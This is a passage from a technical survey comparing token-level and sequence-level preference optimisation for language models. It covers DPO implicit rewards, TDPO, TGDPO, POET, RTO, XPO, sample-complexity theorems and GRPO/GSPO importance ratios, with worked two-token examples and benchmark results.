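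Rafailov and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial responses at each step and extends all of them. They used DPO with three values of $\beta$ to train the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared its summaries with the human-preferred ones for 256 held-out posts. Using five beams instead of one raised the win rate by 10–15%, about as much as an earlier guided-decoding method had gained from a separately trained value function.

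With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. A 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO did best with two beams and got worse with five and seven. Rafailov and colleagues take this as a sign that the search exploits errors in a learned reward. That is plausible, but they don't report results for beam search on the reference model, so the experiment cannot rule out that wide beams harm language models in general.

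### Implicit rewards as credit

If each token's implicit reward is its advantage, DPO should be able to locate the good and bad parts of a response from comparisons of whole responses. Rafailov and colleagues looked for this in the same summarisation model. In one post, a job applicant had asked for between $38,000 and $45,000 and been offered $38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers took a correct summary and changed the offer to "250k" and the job to a "management position". The implicit rewards changed at these two edits and stayed much the same elsewhere. In two other examples, the rewards also identified an invented knee injury and a wrongly mentioned iPhone. Rafailov and colleagues describe these results as qualitative and call for larger studies.

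The theory gives such numbers a more limited meaning than "what the labeller liked". Comparisons of whole responses depend only on sums, and many different token rewards have the same sums. Potential-based shaping describes this freedom. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the prefix and replace the reward by

$$r'(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The added terms cancel along the response in the same way as the soft values did. If $\Phi$ is zero at the prompt and after the end, every response keeps its total, so the preferences and the optimal policy stay the same. In the two-token example, setting $\Phi$ to 1.10 after A and 1.95 after B moves the reward forward:

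| Response | Reward at the end | Reward moved forward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0, then 1.10 | 1.10, then 0 | −0.15, then 0 |
| AB | 0, then 1.10 | 1.10, then 0 | −0.15, then 0 |
| BA | 0, then 1.95 | 1.95, then 0 | 0.13, then 0.56 |
| BB | 0, then 0 | 1.95, then −1.95 | 0.13, then −1.39 |

In the second column, all of the reward for BA goes to the final A, while in the third it goes to the initial B. We can't determine which is right by comparing complete responses. The implicit rewards split the reward in another way, and the total for every response is lower by the starting value of 1.25.

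The implicit rewards are still unique for a given $\beta$ and reference policy if the comparisons fix the reward of every response up to a constant. Those response rewards determine the optimal policy, and therefore the probability of each token. The implicit rewards measure how much a token improves or worsens what the optimal policy can achieve while staying close to the reference policy. This is a useful way to assign credit for an error such as "250k", but it may not match a labeller's reasons. It also changes with $\beta$. With $\beta = 10$, starting with B would have an implicit reward of −0.04 instead of 0.13.

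A response can also have a negative implicit reward even when it is better than the reference policy's average. AA has a reward of 1.10, above the average of 1.04, but its implicit reward is negative because the optimal policy writes it less often than the reference policy does. Averaged over text from the reference policy, the implicit reward equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, so it is negative whenever the model differs from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why DPO often lowers the probability of preferred responses. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference policy on those responses first, so their average implicit reward has to fall.

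### What a limited dataset leaves open

Real datasets compare only a few responses to each prompt. A pair of 200-token responses involves 400 token probabilities, but the DPO loss depends only on the difference between two sums, one for each response, so very different models can fit the data equally well.

Suppose that labellers in the two-token example compare only BA and AB. With rewards of ln 7 for BA and ln 3 for AB, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that they choose BA 70% of the time. One language model can match this by giving B probability 0.7 as the first token and giving A and B probability 1/2 each as the second. Another can give A and B probability 1/2 each as the first token, then give A probability 0.7 after B and B probability 0.3 after A.

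| Response | Reward | Probability if only the first token changes | Probability if only the second token changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA | 1.95 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| AB | 1.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| AA | 1.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| BB | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| **Average reward** | | **1.01** | **1.23** |

Both models reach the lowest possible DPO loss on this pair and give the same probabilities to the two compared responses. The one that credits the first token writes BB more often, and its average reward is slightly below the reference policy's 1.04. In this example, more comparisons would determine how to divide the credit between tokens. For real text, no dataset covers more than a tiny fraction of the possible responses, so that division depends largely on how the network generalises from other prompts.

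Several methods therefore try to add the token-level information that the comparisons leave out. RTO, discussed in the next section, uses the implicit token rewards as a dense reward for PPO. Other methods change the DPO loss.

### TDPO: a penalty at each prefix

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, observed that DPO moves the model away from the reference policy faster on rejected responses than on preferred ones. To control this, their method, TDPO, adds a term that sums the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ between the next-token distributions at each prefix of a response. The usual penalty has the two models in the opposite order. TDPO's version becomes large when the trained model gives very low probability to a token that the reference policy often uses.

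Write $D(y)$ for this sum and $u$ for the difference in implicit reward between the preferred and the rejected response. The first version of the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(u - \beta\,[D(y_l) - D(y_w)]\big)$$

Minimising it tends to push $D(y_w)$ up, which Zeng and colleagues considered bad for stability. Their second version, TDPO₂, treats $D(y_w)$ as a constant when computing the gradient and multiplies the whole bracket by a coefficient $\alpha$, which they set to 0.5.

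The derivation starts from an objective in which each token's value assumes that the reference policy will write the rest of the response. This value differs from the soft value, so the ideal solution of the first version differs from DPO's. In the two-token example, that solution would choose B first with probability 0.47 instead of DPO's 0.57, because the reference policy continues the prefix B badly.

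Zeng and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue preferences. Accuracy against the preferred test responses was 59.4% for DPO, 60.1% for the first version of TDPO and 67.3% for TDPO₂. The entropy of sampled responses, a measure of their diversity, rose from 3.20 with DPO to 4.92 with TDPO₂. But when Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, tested TDPO as a baseline on the newer Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, they got results very close to DPO's. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 30.2% with TDPO and 30.4% with DPO.

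### TGDPO: a weight for each token

Zhu and colleagues weight tokens differently in the DPO loss. They first train a model with ordinary DPO and record the implicit reward $\hat r_t$ of every token in the dataset. They then train again from the start, multiplying each token's log ratio by $1 + \alpha \hat r_t$ in preferred responses and by $1 - \alpha \hat r_t$ in rejected ones. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a token with an implicit reward of 0.4 has a weight of 1.2 in a preferred response and 0.8 in a rejected one. Training therefore concentrates on tokens that seem good in preferred responses and tokens that seem bad in rejected ones.

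When a token in a preferred response has a negative implicit reward, its own term in the loss still pushes its probability up, though less strongly, as long as the weight is positive. Zhu and colleagues write that such a token would gradually lose probability, but the loss does not directly cause this.

The theoretical justification also has a gap. Treating each token as a separate problem produces a normalising constant for every prefix, and the constants do not cancel because two responses pass through different prefixes. Zhu and colleagues drop them, arguing that they do not depend on the model being trained and that the logistic function is increasing. For a single pair, this preserves the direction of improvement but not the fitted probabilities. If labellers prefer one response 73% of the time, the full expression inside the logistic function should equal 1. If the constants contribute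 0.5 of that, the correct margin is 0.5, but dropping them makes the model fit a margin of 1.

TGDPO nevertheless did better than DPO in most tests. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers to general instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and on Arena-Hard, where the opponent is an older GPT-4:

| Model and source of preference labels | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | AlpacaEval 2: TGDPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: TGDPO |
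|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, PairRM | 41.7% | 43.9% | 30.4% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, ArmoRM | 40.8% | 42.5% | 36.2% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ArmoRM | 29.6% | 35.8% | 23.2% | 25.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ArmoRM | 40.8% | 43.0% | 26.4% | 30.7% |

It is less clear that accurate credit produced these gains. Zhu and colleagues took token rewards from two DPO models, one much weaker than the other (34.8% against 41.7% on AlpacaEval 2), and the resulting TGDPO models scored 42.8% and 43.9%. They present this as robustness, but it could also mean that the quality of the token rewards matters little. A test on a model without earlier preference training suggests that quality does matter. TGDPO scored 12.8% with token rewards from DPO and 26.9% with token rewards from SimPO, a DPO variant that uses the average log probability per token and no reference policy.

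### The gap between reward and generation

A model writes from left to right, so an early mistake affects everything after it. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, argue that DPO and SimPO don't account for this. The loss can produce a large difference in reward between two complete responses while the rewards for their openings stay almost equal, and a few early tokens contribute little to the total when hundreds follow. The first model in the table of limited data above has a related fault, in that it fits the comparison perfectly but still generates worse text.

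Their remedy, POET, cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one and then trains as usual. Xiao and colleagues prove that training on prefixes leads to the same optimal policy as training on full responses if the comparison includes the soft value of the prefix where each response stops. The result follows from the cancellation described earlier.

The available labels, however, are for complete responses. In the two-token example, labellers prefer BA to AB 70% of the time, but the theorem would require them to prefer the prefix B to the prefix A only 57% of the time. POET reuses the original label after truncation, which works only if the end of the longer response matters little. To check this, Xiao and colleagues completed the truncated responses with a language model and scored the results with a reward model. The original ranking stayed the same in 91.4% to 98.5%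 of cases, depending on the dataset.

With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, POET raised DPO's AlpacaEval 2 win rate, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers, from 12.9% to 24.7%. With a stronger Llama 3 model, the corrected win rate rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but the uncorrected rate fell from 63.3% to 58.2% and the Arena-Hard score fell from 36.3% to 29.1%.

Much of POET's gain over DPO could come from equalising length rather than from better prefixes. SamPO, which equalises length by computing the reward on a random subset of tokens, brought the Mistral model to 22.4% without favouring early tokens. POET's gain over SimPO is smaller, but it is better evidence that prefixes matter, because SimPO already averages over length. Adding SamPO to SimPO did not help (19.6% against 20.0%), while adding POET raised the result to 24.2%.

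POET works best when the opening of a response determines its quality. When Xiao and colleagues trained the Mistral model to refuse harmful requests, the share of safe answers rose from 45.2% with DPO to 82.1% with POET, since a refusal usually begins in the first few words. On a dataset where truncation preserved only 93.8% of rankings, POET lowered SimPO's corrected win rate by 2.8 points. Xiao and colleagues warn against using it for mathematics, where a good response may differ from a bad one only in its final answer.

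## Whether token-level rewards make learning cheaper

Preference labels are expensive, so it matters how many a training method needs. Theorists measure this by sample complexity, the number of labelled responses or comparisons that guarantees a policy within a small error $\varepsilon$ of the best one. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, argue that the token-level formulation needs far fewer samples than the sequence-level one. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, call the two formulations statistically identical. Both can be right, because the first result assumes that the learner sees a reward for every token, while the second assumes that it sees only which of two complete responses a labeller preferred.

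### When the learner sees a reward for every token

A four-digit combination lock has 10,000 possible codes, and a thief who learns only whether the lock opens may have to try them all. If the lock is faulty and clicks at each correct digit, as long as all the digits before it are correct, the thief can work out one digit at a time. Each digit takes at most nine wrong guesses, so the thief can open the lock within 37 tries.

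Zhong and colleagues prove a version of this for text. Their learner submits complete responses and looks for the best one. The reward for each token is the log probability that a strong language model such as GPT-4 gives it, so the total reward is the log probability of the whole response. They assume that the strong model gives at least one response a probability of $|\mathcal{V}|^{-\xi}$ or more, where $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the vocabulary size, and they expect $\xi$ to be much smaller than the response length $H$. A learner that receives only the total reward may have to try all $|\mathcal{V}|^H$ responses, but they prove a bound of $|\mathcal{V}|^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)}$ for one that receives each token's reward.

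The efficiency gain comes from pruning. A response is never more probable than any of its prefixes, so once a prefix's probability falls below $|\mathcal{V}|^{-\xi}$, the learner can discard every response that begins with it.

The proof undercounts the prefixes that the learner has to discard. For the lock, the correct code has almost all the probability, so $\xi$ is close to 0 and the formula gives about 10 tries, but the thief may need 37. Counting the prefixes at each position separately gives a bound that is up to $H$ times larger, which is a small correction compared with $|\mathcal{V}|^H$.

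The assumptions about feedback matter more than the choice to treat tokens as actions. Token-level rewards help here because the learner receives them and because a bad prefix rules out a good response. Treating tokens as actions doesn't guarantee either condition. In ordinary RLHF, every token before the end marker has a reward of zero, so receiving a reward for each token gives the learner no more information than receiving the total.

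The $|\mathcal{V}|^H$ figure assumes that a learner who sees only total rewards also has no reference policy to start from. If a reference policy assigns probability $p$ to a good response, sampling from that policy finds the response after $1/p$ tries on average, even without token-level rewards. RLHF starts from a model that already writes reasonable text, so $|\mathcal{V}|^H$ greatly overstates the number of tries a sequence-level method needs.

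### When labellers compare complete responses

Huang and colleagues study learning from a fixed dataset of comparisons. Their method, χPO (chi-squared preference optimisation), addresses a weakness of DPO: the KL penalty does too little to keep the policy away from responses that are rare in the data, where the estimated reward is unreliable. χPO replaces the log ratio in the DPO loss:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \quad\text{becomes}\quad \beta\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

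It also clips the difference between the two responses in a pair. The added ratio corresponds to a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than the KL divergence when the policy favours rare responses. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, under the KL penalty alone, and up to roughly 11 with the added penalty.

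The guarantee compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi^*$ that one might have hoped to learn. For a suitable $\beta$, with high probability,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{C \log |\Pi|}{n}}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $n$ the number of comparisons, $R$ the largest possible reward, and $V$ a bound on the differences between implicit rewards. $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in $\Pi$, the class of policies that training could produce. The coefficient $C$ measures coverage and is small when the reference policy often produces the responses that $\pi^*$ would produce. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, pairs sampled from the reference policy, and a class $\Pi$ that contains the optimal policy for the new penalty. It assumes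 nothing about how the reward is divided among tokens.

In an appendix, Huang and colleagues replace the single action with a sequence of token choices. The labels still compare complete responses, and the loss still depends only on the probabilities of complete responses, so the theorem applies unchanged.

Response length still matters because it affects coverage. In the two-token example from the earlier sections, $C$ is 1.39 for the optimal policy and 4 for a policy that always writes BA. If a policy always writes one particular 200-token response, and each token has reference probability 0.9, $C$ is about 1.4 billion, whether one counts the response as one action or as 200.

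The two formulations could in principle differ in which policies they allow. Zhong and colleagues compare a policy that fixes all its actions in advance with one that chooses each action after seeing the current state. In their example, the first action leads to one of two states at random, and the second earns a reward of 1 only if it matches the state. Choosing after seeing the state earns 1 on average, while fixing both actions in advance earns 0.5. But when a language model writes text without outside input, the only randomness between tokens comes from its own choices, so the two kinds of policy can do equally well.

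A second theorem by Zhong and colleagues uses the same feedback as Huang and colleagues, comparisons of complete responses. It assumes that each token's reward is linear, $r(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \theta$, with known features $\phi$ and an unknown $d$-dimensional vector $\theta$. The algorithm estimates $\theta$ from the comparisons, lowers each token's estimated reward according to how uncertain the estimate is, and computes the optimal policy for the lowered rewards. With good coverage, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

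This theorem does not show that learning is more efficient with token-level rewards than with the sequence-level formulation. The token rewards in a response add up to $\theta^\top \sum_t \phi(s_t, y_t)$, which is a linear reward for the whole response with the same $d$ unknowns, so a sequence-level method could use the same structure.

| Result | What the learner observes | Assumption about rewards | Conclusion |
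|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, first theorem | the exact reward of every token | log probabilities under a strong model | token rewards can save exponentially many samples |
| Zhong and colleagues, second theorem | comparisons of complete responses | token rewards linear in known features | the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with good coverage |
| Huang and colleagues | comparisons of complete responses | bounded reward for the whole response | the same guarantee in both formulations |

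The bound in the second theorem also contains a large factor that grows exponentially with response length. If each token's reward is limited to 0.1 and responses have 200 tokens, this factor is about $e^{20}$, or 485 million. It comes from the Bradley–Terry model, under which labellers choose the better response 99.995% of the time when two rewards differ by 10. Distinguishing a difference of 10 from a difference of 12 therefore takes a huge number of comparisons. The factor $e^{2R}$ in the guarantee for χPO also comes from this model, but there $R$ limits the reward of the whole response and need not grow with length.

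Coverage is also hard to achieve. As the previous section showed, comparisons of complete responses do not determine token rewards uniquely. If every token's reward can vary freely, the uncertainty about individual tokens never disappears. The error bound can therefore shrink to zero only if the features link the rewards of different tokens.

### The price of a larger reward model

Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, analyses one algorithm, PbPO, with both kinds of reward model. Each round of PbPO collects one comparison and has two steps:

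1. An exploratory policy writes a response that should differ from the previous policy's response in ways that the data do not yet cover. A labeller compares the two.
2. The algorithm keeps every reward model that fits the comparisons almost as well as the best one. It then picks the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement over the previous policy, judged by whichever of these reward models is least favourable.

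Regret is the total reward lost over $K$ rounds by not using the best policy from the start. Both reward models are linear, with $d$ features:

| | Reward model for responses | Reward model for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Regret of PbPO, at most about | $\kappa d \sqrt{K}$ | $\kappa d H^{3/2} \sqrt{K}$ |
| Regret of any algorithm in the worst case, at least about | $d \sqrt{K}$ | $d H \sqrt{K}$ |
| Comparisons that suffice for error $\varepsilon$ | $\kappa^2 d^2 / \varepsilon^2$ | $\kappa^2 d^2 H^3 / \varepsilon^2$ |

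For 200-token responses, $H^3$ is 8 million. Under these bounds, token-level rewards make learning much harder because Jia gives each position in the response its own parameter vector. The token-level model therefore has $dH$ unknowns instead of $d$, and the limit on the size of the full parameter vector rises from $B$ to $B\sqrt{H}$. Substituting these into the response-level bound gives exactly the token-level bound.

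The extra difficulty in learning comes from a more flexible reward model. If all positions shared one parameter vector, the number of unknowns would drop back to $d$. The constant $\kappa$ adds further difficulty because it grows exponentially with the range of possible reward differences. That range grows with the length of the response when each token can add a fixed amount of reward.

### XPO: exploration and the horizon

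A fixed dataset may contain no good responses. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) considers collecting new comparisons during training. Its analysis covers deterministic contextual MDPs, in which the starting state is random but each action leads to exactly one next state. Text generation is a special case, with the prompt as the starting state.

Online DPO repeatedly samples pairs of responses from the current model, has them labelled, and trains on the results. Xie and colleagues show that it can fail even when there are only two possible responses. If the reference policy almost never produces the better one, labellers may never see it. With $\beta = 0.01$, there is a reference policy for which Online DPO has a substantial chance of staying at least 1/8 below the best achievable objective value for 134,000 rounds.

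XPO compares a response from the current model with one from the reference policy, and adds an exploration bonus to the DPO loss:

$$\alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$$

where the $\tilde y_i$ are the responses sampled from the reference policy. Since training minimises the loss, the bonus lowers the probability of these responses and moves the model towards others.

This term implements optimism, the standard principle of acting on the most favourable view of the world that still fits the data. Under the optimal policy, the reward of any response minus its implicit reward equals the soft value of the prompt, which is 1.25 in the two-token example. If a model writes AA with probability only 0.1 instead of the optimal 3/14, the same subtraction gives 2.01. Such a model would be optimal only if the prompt had much better responses than it does. Sampling from the model either turns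 up good new responses or produces comparisons that correct it.

XPO needs roughly $C_{\text{cov}} \log|\Pi| / \varepsilon^2$ comparisons, omitting other logarithmic factors and factors for the range of rewards. The coverability coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how well a single ideal sampling distribution could cover all the policies in the class. If the class contains two policies, each of which always produces one response, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at most 2, however unlikely those responses are under the reference policy. XPO's guarantee therefore has an advantage over guarantees for passive sampling, which depend on the reference policy's own coverage.

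The horizon enters mainly through $C_{\text{cov}}$, which can be as large as $|\mathcal{V}|^H$ but may be much smaller for a restricted class of policies. Xie and colleagues also give a bound for problems with finitely many states and no other structure, where the error after $T$ rounds is proportional to $\sqrt{H |\mathcal{S}|^2 |\mathcal{A}|^2 / T}$. The explicit factor of $\sqrt{H}$ is mild, but for text the number of states $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of possible prefixes, which grows exponentially with length.

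In many other MDPs, analysing single steps saves data. A robot can reach the same room by many routes, so covering every room takes far less data than covering every route. Xie and colleagues note that for text, coverability over single steps equals coverability over whole responses, because a prefix contains the whole path that led to it, and the last prefix together with the last token is the complete response. The coverability term in their guarantee is therefore the same whether one treats the response as one action or as many.

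The guarantee does not extend to random transitions, such as when a model queries a search engine whose results vary. The link between implicit rewards and the prompt's soft value then no longer holds for each individual response. The evidence from real models is also limited. After three rounds of training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, XPO scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2 (corrected for length) and 27.2% on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.3% and 24.9% for the same procedure without the bonus. Xie and colleagues warn that different random seeds can shift these scores by 3 to 4 points.

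### Labels for outcomes and labels for steps

For reasoning problems, developers can sometimes get labels for each step of a solution (process supervision) rather than only for the final answer (outcome supervision). *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes an early comparison by Lightman and colleagues, who trained a verifier to pick out correct solutions to mathematics problems. Training the verifier on human judgements of every step improved performance by about 8% compared with training it on outcomes.

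*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) examines whether such a gap is unavoidable. Its main theorem is that, under standard assumptions about data coverage, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step labels, up to factors polynomial in the horizon.

A total score can reveal which parts are correct. Suppose a test has 20 true-or-false questions and the teacher reports only the total score. There are about a million possible answer sheets, but a student who changes one answer at a time can work out the whole key from the scores of 21 of them. A combination lock doesn't reveal which digits are correct, because it opens only when all of them are. To learn the code, the learner needs data that include it often enough for the learner to see it work.

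The theorem is consistent with the exponential gap that Zhong and colleagues found because their learner has no data with guaranteed coverage and must find a good response from scratch. When coverage is guaranteed, step labels no longer give an exponential advantage.

Polynomial factors can still be large. With 200 steps, even a factor of $H^2$ is 40,000, so the theorem doesn't rule out step labels being very useful in practice. However, a solution with 20 labelled steps counts as one sample, although it may take 20 human judgements. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* suggests that any performance gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms rather than from a lack of information in outcome labels.

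The same work proves that any policy's advantage function can serve as an optimal process reward if one has a verifier or can sample continuations. This is plausible because the advantages of a response's tokens add up to its reward minus the prompt's average reward, and subtracting the same average from every response's reward doesn't change their ranking. One can estimate these advantages by completing each prefix many times and checking the final answers, as VinePPO does, which requires computation instead of human labels for each step.

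### RTO: token rewards from ordinary comparisons

Zhong and colleagues apply a similar idea to general preference data. Their method, RTO (reinforced token optimisation), never asks labellers about individual tokens. It works as follows:

1. Train a model $\pi_{\text{dpo}}$ with ordinary DPO on comparisons of complete responses.
2. Sample responses from the policy in training, and use the DPO model's implicit reward to score every token.
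3. Update the policy with PPO, and repeat from step 2.

The reward for a token is

$$R_t = \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

and the last token also receives the score of a conventional reward model for the whole response. The first term is the new one, and the second is the usual KL penalty. Zhong and colleagues set $\beta_1$ to 0.05 and $\beta_2$ to 0.01. They include the conventional score to prevent extremely long or short responses.

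The practical method differs from the theoretical algorithm, which uses linear rewards and lowers uncertain ones. The second theorem therefore motivates the practical method but does not apply to it.

The RTO experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. RTO used a conventional reward model with 1 billion parameters, while the PPO baseline used one with 8 billion. RTO beat PPO by 7.5 points on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 and by 4.1 points on style-corrected Arena-Hard. SimPO came closest to RTO among the methods without reinforcement learning, scoring 25.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and 14.5% on Arena-Hard. DPO scored 17.4% and 13.2%, and TDPO 20.1% and 13.2%.

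Three variants help to locate the source of the gain:

| Method | When the reward arrives | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | at the end | 19.5% | 16.2% |
| RTO | at every token | 27.0% | 20.3% |
| RTO's rewards, grouped by sentence | at the end of each sentence | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| RTO's rewards, delayed | at the end | 21.1% | 13.1% |
| RTO's token rewards, used only for shaping | at every token | 27.5% | 19.2% |

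The delayed variant gives each response the same total reward as RTO but does much worse, so the timing of the reward matters. The shaping variant subtracts the sum of the DPO rewards at the last token, which leaves only the conventional model's score as the total. In the two-token example with $\beta_1 = 1$, the response BA would receive 0.13 for the first token and 1.81 for the second, which sum to its original reward of 1.95, apart from rounding. This variant does about as well as full RTO. The DPO model therefore helps mainly by providing reward earlier, and its total score for the response adds little.

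Early rewards may help so much because of how PPO estimates advantages. Both methods use generalised advantage estimation, which mixes observed rewards with the value network's predictions. At the setting of 0.95 that Zhong and colleagues used, a reward's direct influence shrinks by 5% for each token between it and the action. A reward at the end has only 0.6% of its direct influence on a token 100 positions earlier, and the rest has to come from the value network's predictions. A reward at the token itself has its full effect immediately, which helps a lot if those predictions are poor.

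Zhong and colleagues also trained both methods on fractions of the data. RTO matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data and kept improving after PPO had levelled off. They present this as support for their theorems. The result is good evidence that RTO uses data more efficiently than their version of PPO, but it does not test the first theorem, because no labeller supplied token rewards. RTO's token scores come from the same kind of whole-response comparisons as PPO's reward model. Huang and colleagues' result is about the information in those comparisons, so one algorithm could still use that information better than another.

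### The case for one reward per response

If PPO's difficulty lies in its value network, another remedy is to remove the network. Ahmadian and colleagues did this in 2024 by returning to REINFORCE and treating each whole response as a single action, as in a bandit problem. They argued that PPO guards against noisy gradients, which are a serious problem when a policy is trained from scratch but a mild one in RLHF, because RLHF starts from a capable model.

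RTO and REINFORCE each outperformed PPO in separate experiments, so comparing them directly would be more informative than comparing each with PPO. Zhong and colleagues cite Ahmadian and colleagues but include no REINFORCE-style method among their baselines. Their experiments show that dense rewards help PPO overcome a weakness, but not how much dense rewards would help a method without that weakness.

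In the reasoning experiments described earlier, Samineni and colleagues (2025) found that GRPO roughly matched PPO on grade-school mathematics. In separate experiments, VinePPO, which estimates prefix values by sampling, beat methods that give every token equal credit. A single reward per response therefore seems enough to match PPO with an ordinary value network, but accurate token-level credit can still improve results further.

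The gain also requires extra computation, because VinePPO has to generate many additional continuations, and RTO has to train a DPO model first and run it on every sampled response. For short answers from a model that already does well, averaging out the noise in a single reward with more samples may take little computation. In a long derivation with one wrong step, a single reward penalises hundreds of correct tokens along with the faulty ones, so better credit assignment is more likely to justify the extra computation.

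## Correcting for an outdated policy by token or by response

Generating long responses takes up much of the time in reinforcement learning. Developers therefore sample a large batch of responses, split it into smaller batches, and run one gradient update on each. After the first update, the remaining responses come from an older version of the policy. Token-level and sequence-level REINFORCE have the same gradient for responses from the current policy, but both need a correction for older responses, and correcting each token gives a different result from correcting the whole response.

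A mismatch can also arise without any update, because developers usually generate responses with one program and train the model with another. Small differences in arithmetic make the same model assign slightly different probabilities in each program.

### Importance ratios

Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another. For any function $f$ of the response,

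$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\, f(y)\right]$$

The fraction is the importance ratio of the response. By the chain rule, it is the product of the token ratios $\rho_t = \pi(y_t \mid s_t) / \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)$.

In the two-token example from the earlier sections, suppose the samples come from the uniform reference policy and the current policy is the optimal one:

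| Response | Reward | First token's ratio | Second token's ratio | Response ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1.10 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.86 |
| AB | 1.10 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.86 |
| BA | 1.95 | 1.14 | 1.75 | 2 |
| BB | 0 | 1.14 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

The old policy generates each response equally often, and its average reward is 1.04. Multiplying each reward by the response ratio before averaging gives 1.44, which is exactly the expected reward of the current policy.

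Weighting each token by its own ratio can update the policy in the wrong direction. Under the current policy, responses that start with B have an average reward of 1.70, and those that start with A have an average of 1.10. But the sampled responses that start with B have an average reward of 0.97. Both of these responses have the same first-token ratio, 1.14, so weighting by it can't correct their average. The update therefore makes A, rather than B, more likely as the first token.

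Even the exact ratio can only reweight responses sampled from the old policy. As the two policies diverge, a few responses carry most of the weight and the estimate becomes unreliable. PPO and its successors therefore also clip the ratio.

### The GRPO and GSPO objectives

GRPO gives every token in a response the same group-based advantage, but each token has its own ratio. Write $\hat A_i$ for the advantage of response $i$ in a group of $G$, $\rho_{i,t}$ for the ratio of its token $t$, and $H_i$ for its number of tokens. Without the optional KL penalty, the objective is

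$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{H_i}\sum_{t=1}^{H_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)\right]$$

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, proposed a replacement called GSPO, which the Qwen team at Alibaba used to train its Qwen3 models. It has one ratio per response, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

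$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/H_i}, \qquad J_{\text{GSPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(s_i\hat A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(s_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)\right]$$

Clipping in GSPO removes a whole response from the gradient, whereas in GRPO it removes single tokens. Where neither method clips, the gradients are

$$\nabla J_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\hat A_i}{H_i}\sum_{t=1}^{H_i}\rho_{i,t}\,\nabla\log\pi(y_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})\right]$$

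$$\nabla J_{\text{GSPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\hat A_i}{H_i}\sum_{t=1}^{H_i}s_i\,\nabla\log\pi(y_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})\right]$$

The two gradients differ only in the weight on each token, $\rho_{i,t}$ or $s_i$. When the current and old policies are the same, both weights are 1, so the gradients are identical.

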